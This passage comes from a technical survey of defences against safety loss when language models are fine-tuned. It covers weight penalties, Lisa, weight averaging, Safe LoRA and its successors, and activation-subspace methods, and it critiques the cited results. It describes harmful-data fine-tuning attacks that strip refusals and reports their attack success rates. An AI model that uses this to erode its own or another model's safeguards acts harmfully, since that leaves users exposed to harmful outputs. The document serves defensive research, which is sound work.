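Springer and colleagues prove a general version. They call its premises the Alignment Instability Condition: a few directions hold nearly all the curvature for safety, the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and the second-order term has a component of at least $\gamma$ in them. Movement into these sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2$, minus small corrections, and the loss of safety grows at least as fast as $t^4$. A fourth power grows very slowly at first, so finding no change in safety early in a run is weaker evidence than it seems that safety will hold later.

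The resulting loss of safety is inevitable only if the condition holds, though the authors call it structurally inevitable. They didn't measure the second-order term, on which the result depends, because computing it took too much computation. The theorem also covers only an initial period of training, of unknown length, and assumes plain gradient descent on a fixed loss. Reasoning RL usually meets neither assumption, because the model generates new training data as it trains and the usual optimizers rescale each weight's gradient.

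Their experiments test other parts of the theory and show the predicted concentration of curvature in a few directions. They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets and computed $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ for each weight change. They computed $F$ from safe answers and used a random projection to reduce its size. With full fine-tuning, this score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage, but with LoRA it had no clear relation to the damage.

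The harm varied a lot between the models. A judge rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 grade-school maths problems, Qwen's average rose from 1.24 to 3.42, and LLaMA's from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, LLaMA's stayed at 1.10. So at least one model could learn from a little mathematics without becoming measurably less safe.

Springer and colleagues conclude that defences which project updates away from sensitive directions account only for the model's state at the start of training, but their theorem describes training with no defence. In the two-weight example, removing the $s$ component from every update keeps $s$ at zero as long as refusals depend on $s$ alone. An output KL penalty on safety prompts with $\beta=0.1$ slows the drift without stopping it. At $t=1$, $s$ is about 0.009 instead of 0.05, and the safety KL is 0.004 instead of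 0.125. The projection would fail if training changed which direction refusals depend on, and the shifting curvature that Guo and colleagues measured suggests it might. The KL penalty would respond to such a change without anyone identifying the new direction.

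## Tests of penalties and averaging that hold weights near the aligned model

In theory, EWC should preserve refusals better than a plain L2 penalty if its Fisher values come from safety prompts. The groups that developed weight penalties for language models mostly didn't test this. One replaced the Fisher values with a substitute that takes less compute, another computed them on the new task, and another called a plain L2 penalty EWC. The largest drops in attack success rate came from smaller training steps and weight averaging, neither of which uses Fisher values.

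### Fisher values for billions of weights

In practice, a developer estimates the Fisher diagonal by averaging the aligned model's squared gradients over a set $\mathcal D$ of prompts and answers:

$$F_i\approx\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2.$$

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, use this formula with the answers from the training data, so theirs is the empirical Fisher. They wanted to stop preference training from undoing what a model had learned about following instructions. Their baseline, DPO, trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and its memory use on LLaMA2-7B peaked at 52.77 GB. Adding EWC and a schedule that alternates between instruction and preference training raised the peak to 73.55 GB and made training take 1.64 times as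 long.

They therefore designed a cheaper version, which has one importance value for each unit of parameters instead of one per weight. The value depends on how far the unit moved during instruction training. If $C_i$ is the mean squared change of the weights in unit $i$, then

$$F_i=F_{\max}\,\frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}.$$

This version used 61.13 GB and took 1.26 times as long as DPO. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the reference answers 58.10% of the time, compared with 58.32% for the version with real Fisher values and 54.23% for DPO.

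The formula that takes less compute probably gives every unit almost the same importance. If the weights in one unit moved by about 0.001 and those in another didn't move, the two values of $C_i$ are 0.000001 and 0, and the exponentials are 1.000001 and 1. Unless the code rescales the changes first, the penalty is effectively a proximal L2 penalty. Its near-tie with real EWC would then mean that the Fisher values contributed very little on this task.

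Wang and colleagues chose $F_{\max}$ and the number of alternations on validation data. On the same data, removing the penalty but keeping the alternation lowered the win rate from 60.10% to 54.75%, so some kind of anchor helped. Freezing the 20% of parameters that scored as most important gave a lower win rate on the test prompts than penalizing changes to them (56.95% against 58.10%). They did not measure refusals. Their closest test of safety was a human rating of toxicity, where a higher score means less toxic, and the PPO version of their method scored slightly worse than ordinary RLHF (8.48 against 8.87).

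With LoRA, Fisher values take much less memory because only the small matrices $A$ and $B$ need them. But the gradient for $A$ equals $B^\top$ times the gradient for the full matrix, and $B$ starts at zero, so every entry of $A$ has a Fisher value of exactly zero at the aligned model. EWC on a fresh adapter therefore penalizes changes only to $B$. The Fisher values for $B$ also depend on the starting $A$, which training can then change without penalty. To protect the weights themselves, a developer has to compute Fisher values for the full matrix and penalize the product $BA$, which loses most of the memory savings.

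### A Fisher penalty on part of each update

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, keep some of the interactions between weights that EWC drops. For each LoRA layer they estimate a Fisher matrix from about 256 examples and take its top eigenvectors until these account for 80% of the total curvature. Projecting onto those eigenvectors with a matrix $P$ splits the update $\Delta W=BA$ into a supposedly alignment-critical part and the rest:

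$$\Delta W_A=P\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W_T=(I-P)\,\Delta W.$$

The training loss then includes a Fisher-weighted penalty on $\Delta W_A$, a separate penalty on $\Delta W_T$, and a term that discourages the two parts from overlapping.

DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts, was built to test the method. The aligned model refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts. After fine-tuning on summarization, it refused 71.4% with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% with the new method. The new method's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was within 0.4 points of LoRA's, and its training took less than 15% longer.

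These results are hard to rely on because Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task. Its top directions are therefore the ones that summarization is most sensitive to, which may not be the ones refusals depend on. As a check, they pushed the model along each eigenvector and found that refusals fell more for those with larger eigenvalues. That might only mean that directions that matter for one kind of text tend to matter for all kinds.

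The overlap term has a stranger problem. It includes a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$, but $P$ is a projection, so $P^2=P$ and

$$\langle \Delta W_A,\Delta W_T\rangle=\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Delta W^\top P(I-P)\,\Delta W\big)=0.$$

The cosine is always zero, so this penalty can't affect training. Yet Das and colleagues report that removing it increased the loss of alignment by 11.4%. Their main claim, that they reduced this loss by up to 50%, also doesn't match refusal figures that show no loss. They say they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3, a size Meta did not release.

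The paper compares the method with ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not with a plain L2 penalty. So even if the refusal figures hold up, the experiment can't show that the Fisher matrix was responsible. The paper also reports that the results are sensitive to the penalty strengths and the number of protected directions, which a user would have to tune again for each task.

### A proximal penalty with a moving anchor

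A proximal L2 penalty needs no gradients on safety prompts, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, built a defence around one. (The name stands for lazy safety alignment.) They had in mind a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of which may be harmful. Lisa alternates between two kinds of training. Starting from weights $w_t$, it first takes $K_1$ steps on safety data, with loss $f$, and then $K_2$ steps on the customer's data, with loss $h$:

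$$\tilde w_{t+1}\approx\arg\min_w\; f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2,$$

$$w_{t+1}\approx\arg\min_w\; h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-\tilde w_{t+1}\|^2.$$

By default, $K_1$ is 100, $K_2$ is 900 and $\rho$ is 1. The penalty pulls the weights toward their values when training last switched between the two datasets, not toward the original aligned model.

Suppose the customer's data pull a single weight upward with a constant gradient $g$, and the safety loss doesn't depend on that weight. With a fixed anchor at $a$, the weight stops at $w=a+g/\rho$, where the penalized loss is lowest. Lisa anchors each round where the previous one ended, so after $T$ rounds the weight can be $Tg/\rho$ away from where it began. Huang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, or 20 rounds, which allows twenty times the distance of a fixed anchor with the same $\rho$. The penalty limits only how fast the model drifts, so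 the safety data have to stop the drift from accumulating.

The main experiment used the base version of Llama2-7B, which was given safety training on 10,000 examples using SFT. The model was then fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA on 5,000 examples of SST-2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Between 0 and 30% of the 5,000 examples were harmful instructions with harmful answers. The table shows averages over five such proportions.

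| Method | ASR | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 48.28% | 95.32% |
| Alternating datasets, no penalty | 46.12% | 95.18% |
| Proximal penalty, no safety data | 32.46% | 87.02% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.58% | 94.75% |
| Baseline named EWC | 42.94% | 18.23% |

The model was weakly aligned before fine-tuning, with an ASR of 33.9%. Ordinary SFT raised the ASR by about 14 points, and Lisa raised it by about 6. Alternation alone prevented only 2 points of the rise. The proximal penalty clearly accounted for most of the safety benefit. On its own, it kept the ASR slightly below the starting value but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

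Lisa's result still can't be credited to L2 distance alone, because Lisa also trains on the same 10,000 safety examples used for the original safety training. Without them, the model either loses accuracy or, with a weaker penalty, presumably loses more safety.

The baseline that Huang and colleagues call EWC uses no Fisher values. They describe it as an unweighted penalty on the squared distance from the fixed aligned weights, which makes it a proximal L2 penalty. Its accuracy was 18% on a two-way choice, where guessing would give 50%, so the model had mostly not learned to answer with the right labels. Their run with only the proximal term seems to use almost the same method, since they attribute its lower accuracy to the pull toward the initial weights, yet it reached 87%. The two runs must differ in penalty strength, in whether the anchor moved, or in some detail of the code. Huang and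 colleagues tried seven values of $\rho$ for Lisa but show no such search for the baseline. The baseline's failure is therefore not evidence about elastic weight consolidation. Alssum and colleagues did test EWC against harmful requests, in a comparison that a later section covers.

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 10 lowered Lisa's ASR from 49.0% to 36.3%, and accuracy on the film reviews fell by only a point. Film reviews are an easy task, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Lisa cut Llama2-7B's ASR from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy dropped from 22.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy also fell for the smaller OPT-2.7B, from 6.6% to 2.4%, but rose for Mistral-7B, from 24.3% to 28.0%. The effect on harder tasks seems to vary a lot between models.

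Lisa took 8.3% longer to run than SFT and used 3.14 GB more memory, of which the penalty accounts for only 0.26 GB. The overhead is small because, with LoRA, the penalty covers only the trainable adapter. But distance between adapter parameters doesn't always reflect a change in the model. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ moves the parameters a long way but leaves $BA$ and the model's behaviour unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa only on models safety-trained with SFT, and list its use after RLHF as an open question.

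### Smaller steps and averaged weights

Ordinary training settings also determine how far the weights move. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that bad settings cause much of the safety loss that other groups attribute to fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 everyday instructions with answers, using the same learning rate (0.00002) and batch size (8) as Qi's group. After fine-tuning, the ASR on 520 harmful requests was 15.96%.

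They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update, and the number of passes through the data. Lower learning rates and larger batches gave safer models, and they trained the models with lower learning rates for longer to compensate. The best combination had an ASR of 4.62%, and its score on MT-Bench, a 1-to-10 rating of answers to general instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, tuning lowered the ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

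The fall from 16% to about 5% is good evidence that the usual recipe is worse for safety than it has to be, but it probably overstates what a developer would get in practice. Kim and colleagues describe no separate set of harmful requests for choosing the settings, so the best result may be partly due to luck. The percentages also come from a phrase search, which counts an answer as safe if it contains wording such as "illegal", "unethical" or even "Hello!". On WildJailbreak, which uses tricks to get harmful requests past refusals, the improvement was proportionally much smaller, from 57.50% to 48.85%, with GPT-4o as the judge. The score on harmless prompts from the same collection fell from 80.48 to 74.76.

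Their own method needs no search over settings. It keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The table compares it with the alternatives on Dolly.

| Method | Uses safety data | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Best tuned settings | No | 4.62% | 4.89 |
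| L2 penalty | No | 14.42% | 3.81 |
| Moving average | No | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Mixing in stored safety examples | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 |
| Removing conflicts with safety gradients (A-GEM) | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 |

The moving average also worked on other models. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B had an ASR of 63.46%, which averaging reduced to 3.08%. For Phi-3, averaging reduced the ASR from 49.04% to 1.54%. WildJailbreak was again much harder, and Qwen still answered 70.55% of its harmful requests.

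The formula doesn't explain these gains. Kim and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.1 in their description of the setup, but in their comparison of several values it was 0.25 that gave the 2.70%. With $\eta=0.25$, the starting weights make up less than a thousandth of the average after five steps. If training runs as usual and the average merely follows it, the averaged model is about a third of a step behind the ordinary one, which can't account for a drop from 16% to 3%. If each step instead starts from the average, the formula reduces to

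$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t}=\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the ordinary update. That is the same as cutting the learning rate by a quarter.

A third possibility is that the code averages with the original weights at every step. This would fit the paper's description of the method as using the original model's parameters. The method would then be a form of the anchored weight decay that Latif and colleagues use, with 25% of the displacement removed each time. Even if the updates all pointed the same way, the model could never get further from its starting point than three updates' worth, so it would stay safe because it had hardly changed. MT-Bench might not show this, since it tests general instruction following, which the chat model could do before fine-tuning. A score on held-out Dolly examples would better show whether the averaged model had learned anything from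 the data.

The L2 penalty did little on Dolly. On Alpaca, the ASR stayed at 18.46% and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.13. Kim and colleagues report only one result for it on each dataset, so it's unclear whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

### Distance and direction

A weight penalty that treats all directions alike can protect safety only by keeping the change small. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. Among their fine-tuned models, those further from the original weights tended to have higher ASRs. The direction of the changes could also contribute to that correlation, but another of their experiments held the direction fixed. They averaged a fine-tuned model's weights equally with the original ones, which halves the distance from the original without changing the direction. This brought the ASR below 3%, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady.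 By the quadratic approximation, halving the distance should cut the KL divergence from the aligned model to a quarter, so we would expect a large gain.

The direction in which the weights move seems to matter even more. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had largely stopped refusing, while its general ability was declining only slowly. Noise of that size has a Euclidean length of about 16 in a single 4096 by 4096 matrix and about 335 over seven billion weights. The fine-tuned models in their comparison had moved roughly 6 or less. If that is the ordinary Euclidean distance over the whole model, fine-tuning did serious damage while moving the weights less than a fiftieth as far as the noise did.

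The choice of fine-tuning data also affected the attack success rate (ASR). Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed explanations, and the ASR was 0%. With 50,000 examples it was 0.19%. Samples of similar size from Dolly and Alpaca gave 15.96% and 18.46%. The ORCA models also scored well on MT-Bench. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA was slightly more similar to a set of safety examples than the other datasets were, but they considered the similarity too low to fully explain the result. They don't report how far the ORCA models' weights moved, so a smaller change in the weights could be part of the explanation.

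The same kind of penalty may look useful in one experiment and useless in another because the new data push the weights in different directions. When they push in a damaging direction, the penalty has to be strong enough to stop nearly all movement, so the model learns less. When they push elsewhere, the penalty only slows learning. A method that could identify the damaging directions and block only those would let the model learn far more of the new task.

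## Projecting low-rank updates with Safe LoRA and its successors

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and the chat model they trained from it. The difference between their weights captures everything that chat training changed, including safety behaviour. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that updates pointing in the same direction as this difference are safe, and reduces LoRA updates that point elsewhere. Later methods find the safety subspace differently or restrict updates outside it less strictly.

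### The Safe LoRA algorithm

For each weight matrix with a LoRA update, the method takes four steps:

1. Compute the alignment matrix, $V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}$.
2. Form $C=VV^\top/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries.
3. Multiply the update $\Delta W=BA$ by $C$, and compute the cosine similarity between the result and the original update:

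$$\cos(\Delta W, C\Delta W)=\frac{\langle \Delta W,\,C\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}.$$

4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. A similarity of 1 means $C$ changed only the size of the update, and a low similarity means most of the update pointed away from the alignment matrix.

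All of this happens after fine-tuning. It needs no prompts, gradients or further training, only the weights of the two models, which the GPU can load one layer at a time. Because $C(BA)=(CB)A$, the developer can replace $B$ with $CB$, so the adapter stays the same size.

Take an example with two rows and two columns:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

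Here chat training changed only the top row, while fine-tuning mostly changed the bottom row. $VV^\top$ has a single non-zero entry, 4, and $\|V\|_F=2$, so

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The similarity is $2/(\sqrt{10}\times 2)\approx0.32$. This is below 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used in one of their main experiments, so at that setting Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projected version. The 3 in the bottom row becomes 0, and the 1 in the top row becomes 2.

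### The exact projector and the fast form

That doubling shows that $C$ isn't a projector. A projector leaves anything already in its subspace unchanged, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying $C$ twice would turn the 1 into a 4.

Hsu and colleagues start from the exact projector, $\hat C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, and offer $C$ as a faster approximation. In the example $V^\top V$ has no inverse, but the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives

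$$\hat C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat C\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two forms differ much more when chat training has changed every row. Write $V$ as a sum of its singular directions, $V=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$, where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\sigma_i$ says how far the weights moved along each. Then

$$\hat C=\sum_{i:\,\sigma_i>0}u_iu_i^\top,\qquad C=\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|V\|_F}\,u_iu_i^\top.$$

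The exact projector keeps every direction that chat training changed, however slightly. If $V$ has full row rank, the $u_i$ cover the whole space and $\hat C$ is the identity matrix, so it returns every update unchanged. Every similarity is then 1, and no layer falls below the threshold. Changing the bottom-right entry of $V$ in the example from 0 to 0.1 is enough to cause this. The same change barely affects $C$, which still multiplies the top row by about 2 and now multiplies the bottom row by 0.005.

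So when chat training adjusts every weight, as it usually does, the exact projector should leave the update unchanged in most layers. Any effect comes from $C$, which weights directions by their squared singular values and so favours the few in which the weights moved most.

The paper's own results don't quite fit this. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. Ordinary LoRA scored 4.66, $C$ lowered the score to 1.055, and the exact form $\hat C$ lowered it to 1.18. If $\hat C$ had been the identity matrix, the score would have stayed at 4.66. Either the alignment matrices did not have full rank, or the computed inverse was far from exact, which can easily happen when some singular values are thousands of times larger than others. The fast form, $C$, also did slightly better on general instructions,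 with an MT-Bench score of 6.34 against 5.96, and took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17.

Oddly, the size of $C$ also depends on the size of $V$. In the example, if chat training had moved the weights a hundred times less, the similarity would still be 0.32, but the replacement entry would be 0.02 instead of 2. Real alignment matrices have small entries, so $C$ may shrink an update almost to nothing as well as redirect it.

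### Results for Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer. They tested three datasets: the 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogues to summarize mixed with those 100 examples, and about 50,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The task score in the table is MT-Bench for the harmful examples and Alpaca. For the dialogues, it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

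| Model and data | ASR before | ASR, LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogues | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% | 5.85 | 5.05 |
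| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dialogues | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37% | 49.04% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | 49.95% | 46.49% |

The impressive results on purely harmful data prove little. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that test, and the repaired Llama-2 model scored almost exactly the same as the original, with the same ASR and an MT-Bench score of 6.34 compared with 6.31. We would expect this if $C$ had simply erased the update. Hsu and colleagues didn't include a control that shrinks every update by the same factor.

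The dialogue results are better evidence because the model had room to improve, with Llama-2 starting at a ROUGE score of 34%. Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning while projecting 7 of the 64 updates. Llama-3 needed about 35% of its updates projected. Gemma lost more of its task score and still answered about a third of harmful requests.

Mixing ten safety examples into the training data, a much simpler defence, did about as well as Safe LoRA on the dialogues, with an ASR of 10.30% on Llama-2 and 8.48% on Llama-3. Ten examples were far too few for the 50,000 Alpaca instructions, where the ASR stayed at 80% and Safe LoRA did much better.

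The sizes of these gains are uncertain. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured by searching answers for refusal phrases. On Alpaca, this method counted 86.67% of answers as successful attacks, although GPT-4 rated their average harmfulness at only 2.25 out of 5. Results for similar mixtures also vary a lot. In another experiment with 10% harmful data, ordinary LoRA had an ASR of 18.18% instead of 45.45%.

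Safe LoRA can also require data to choose how many updates to project. When Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the dialogue data to 30% and 50%, they projected 18 and 34 updates instead of 7. A developer who doesn't know what is in the training data would have to choose the number by testing the model on harmful prompts.

### The threshold and the pair of models

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep the similarity test but do something else with the layers that fail it. They first train a second adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. Wherever the task update scores below the threshold, they blend the two adapters:

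$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.7 or 0.8, a layer that fails the test still keeps most of what it learned.

Their best thresholds lay between 0.6 and 0.8, about twice the value that Hsu and colleagues used for Llama-2. At these thresholds they merged 28 of 64 updates for Llama-2, 29 of 64 for Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 for the Qwen models. A layer loses less from blending than from projection, which probably explains why they could merge so many. In both methods, a higher threshold made the model safer but worse at its task. Merging as few as eight updates made the model much safer.

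Djuhera and colleagues also tested which models should define the alignment matrix. For Qwen-2, they compared a subspace built with the base model against one built with a model they had tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections came out the same, and the choice mainly changed the threshold needed. Hsu and colleagues had similarly replaced the base model for Llama-2 with a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples, and the final harmfulness scores were nearly the same. Djuhera and colleagues also say that an off-the-shelf instruct model is not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their using one by default.

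These checks make the method easier to use, but they don't show that $V$ isolates safety, because the difference between a base model and a chat model also contains what the model learned about following instructions and holding a conversation.

SafeMERGE clearly beat Safe LoRA on safety in the SafeMERGE paper's tests. After fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 22.3%, with a maths accuracy of 74.4%, and SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.2%, with an accuracy of 72.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the unsafe share fell from 28.3% to 15.1% with Safe LoRA and 8.8% with SafeMERGE. However, SafeMERGE had the advantage of an adapter trained on refusals, and simply mixing 2,500 safety examples into the maths data gave unsafe shares of 13.7% for Qwen and 12.5% for Llama.

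A simpler baseline in the same experiments merged the fine-tuned weights with the original instruct model's weights in every layer. On Llama-2 it did about as well as Safe LoRA, with 9.5% unsafe answers against 10.2% and a maths accuracy of 25.9% against 26.2%. On Qwen-2.5 it was slightly safer, but its maths accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 78.1% for Safe LoRA. Choosing which layers to modify therefore helped preserve maths accuracy, at least on that model.

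### AsFT and the "narrow safety basin"

Safe LoRA cuts the update only once training is over. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, turn the cut into a penalty that acts throughout training:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-\hat C)\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

The matrix $I-\hat C$ picks out the part of the update that lies outside the alignment subspace.

Yang and colleagues justify this with a perturbation experiment. They moved an aligned model's weights along the alignment direction and along the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data pushes the model, and recorded how far they could go in each before safety broke down. For Llama-2, that relative distance was 0.1287 along the alignment direction and 0.0099 along the harmful one. The figures were 0.6594 and 0.0149 for Qwen-2, and 0.3069 and 0.0046 for Gemma-2. They call this long, thin region of safe weights a "narrow safety basin".

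The asymmetry looks real, but it doesn't show that every direction outside the alignment subspace is dangerous. The harmful direction comes from training on harmful data, so a loss of safety along it is expected. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet earlier work on the safety basin found that models tolerate random changes fairly well.

Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful direction has an average cosine similarity of only 0.00063 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two random 4096 by 4096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in magnitude, so the harmful value is close to chance and the reported random value is unexpectedly high. If harmful training simply reversed chat training, the cosine would be clearly negative.

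It's also unclear what the penalty does in practice. If $\hat C$ is the exact projector for a layer's alignment matrix and that matrix has full row rank, then $I-\hat C$ is zero and the penalty vanishes. If the alignment direction is instead one long vector of weights, the penalty covers all but one of very many directions, so it is almost identical to a proximal L2 penalty. An ablation in the paper is consistent with the second case. Penalizing the part of the update outside the alignment direction made the model safer, while penalizing only the part along it did nothing, as we'd expect if nearly the whole update lies outside.

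Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The average attack success rate was 35.50% with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.50% with Safe LoRA and 6.90% with AsFT, which also had the highest average accuracy, 65.63%. Lisa, the closest baseline to an L2 penalty, had an attack success rate of 10.80% and an accuracy of 63.02%. They didn't test a plain L2 penalty with a fixed anchor, which would show whether the alignment direction matters.

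### Shrinking instead of cutting

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) again corrects the adapter after training, but replaces the all-or-nothing cut with a gradual one. It keeps only the strongest singular directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared size, which avoids the exact projector becoming the identity. It also uses separate projectors for the directions a matrix writes to and the directions it reads from.

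The two projectors split the update into four blocks. The block inside both subspaces stays as it is. For each other block $\Delta W_b$, the method looks for the replacement $X_b$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|X_b-\Delta W_b\|^2+\tfrac12\lambda_b\|X_b\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $X_b=\Delta W_b/(1+\lambda_b)$. The penalty $\lambda_b$ is the block's squared size divided by the squared size of the inside block plus 5% of the whole update's:

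$$\lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}.$$

In the earlier example the inside block holds the 1, so $E_{\text{in}}=1$. The 3 lies in the right column but the wrong row, so its block has $E_b=9$, and the total is 10. This gives $\lambda_b=9/1.5=6$, and the 3 shrinks to 3/7:

$$\Delta W^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.43&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $\lambda_b$ cannot exceed 20, the method removes at most about 95% of any block. A final step reduces the result to the adapter's original rank.

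Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.69% to 60.58%. Safe LoRA left it at 62.12%, while CSULoRA cut it to 1.73% and kept 5.6 of the 9.4 points that the model had gained on an instruction-following test. Both corrections worked on Gemma-3-4B-it, where the ASR was 48.85% without correction, 4.04% with Safe LoRA and 1.35% with CSULoRA.

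Safe LoRA's failure on the Llama model may be due to the threshold. The CSULoRA group used 0.5, the default in the released code, and also tried 0.35, which projected very few updates and gave almost the same results as ordinary LoRA. The group reports no test of a higher value, but Djuhera and colleagues found that the best settings for the same similarity test were above 0.5. Other groups' scores for Safe LoRA, which the next section covers, also differ widely. CSULoRA's own safety scores rely on a search for refusal phrases, and the group did not test whether shrinking the whole update evenly would have worked as well.

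### Subspaces taken from activations

Three other groups choose the directions by running text through the model instead of using the alignment matrix. They look at the model's activations, the vectors that each layer receives and produces.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, choose a subspace of a layer's outputs that is active on the new task and quiet on harmful requests. For task outputs $X_+$ and safety outputs $X_-$ they compute the average matrices $\text{Cov}_+=\mathbb E[X_+X_+^\top]$ and $\text{Cov}_-=\mathbb E[X_-X_-^\top]$, and combine them:

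$$\Delta\text{Cov}=(1-\beta)\,\text{Cov}_+-\beta\,\text{Cov}_-.$$

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the task activity inside it is $\mathrm{Tr}(Q^\top\text{Cov}_+Q)$, and safety activity is calculated the same way. The best subspace therefore maximizes $\mathrm{Tr}(Q^\top\Delta\text{Cov}\,Q)$ and is spanned by the eigenvectors of $\Delta\text{Cov}$ with the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the average squared output along two axes is 4 and 3 for the task, and 4 and 0 for harmful requests. With $\beta=0$, the method picks the first axis. With $\beta=0.5$, the values of $\Delta\text{Cov}$ along the axes are 0 and 1.5, so it picks the second, which harmful requests don't use.

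Training then starts from $B=Q$ and $A=Q^\top W_0$, and the method subtracts this initial $BA$ from the frozen weights so that the model's initial behaviour doesn't change. The method doesn't keep $B$ inside the chosen subspace afterwards. In a short run at a low learning rate, $B$ can't move far from it, but the protection would presumably weaken in a long run.

The tests of SC-LoRA were short. After one pass through a set of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave answers with the worst rating to eight of 330 harmful questions (2.4%) when trained with ordinary LoRA, and to none when trained with SC-LoRA at $\beta=0.9$. This was a single run, and the original model gave four such answers. On maths data with 1% harmful examples, the model trained with SC-LoRA lost almost no safety and scored 3.79 points higher on GSM8K than with full fine-tuning.

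A stronger constraint comes from the inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, collect the input vectors $X$ that a layer receives when the model reads harmful prompts. They then build a projector $P$ onto the null space of these inputs, the directions that the harmful prompts never use, and apply it to the adapter. Since $PX=0$,

$$(W'+BAP)\,X=W'X,$$

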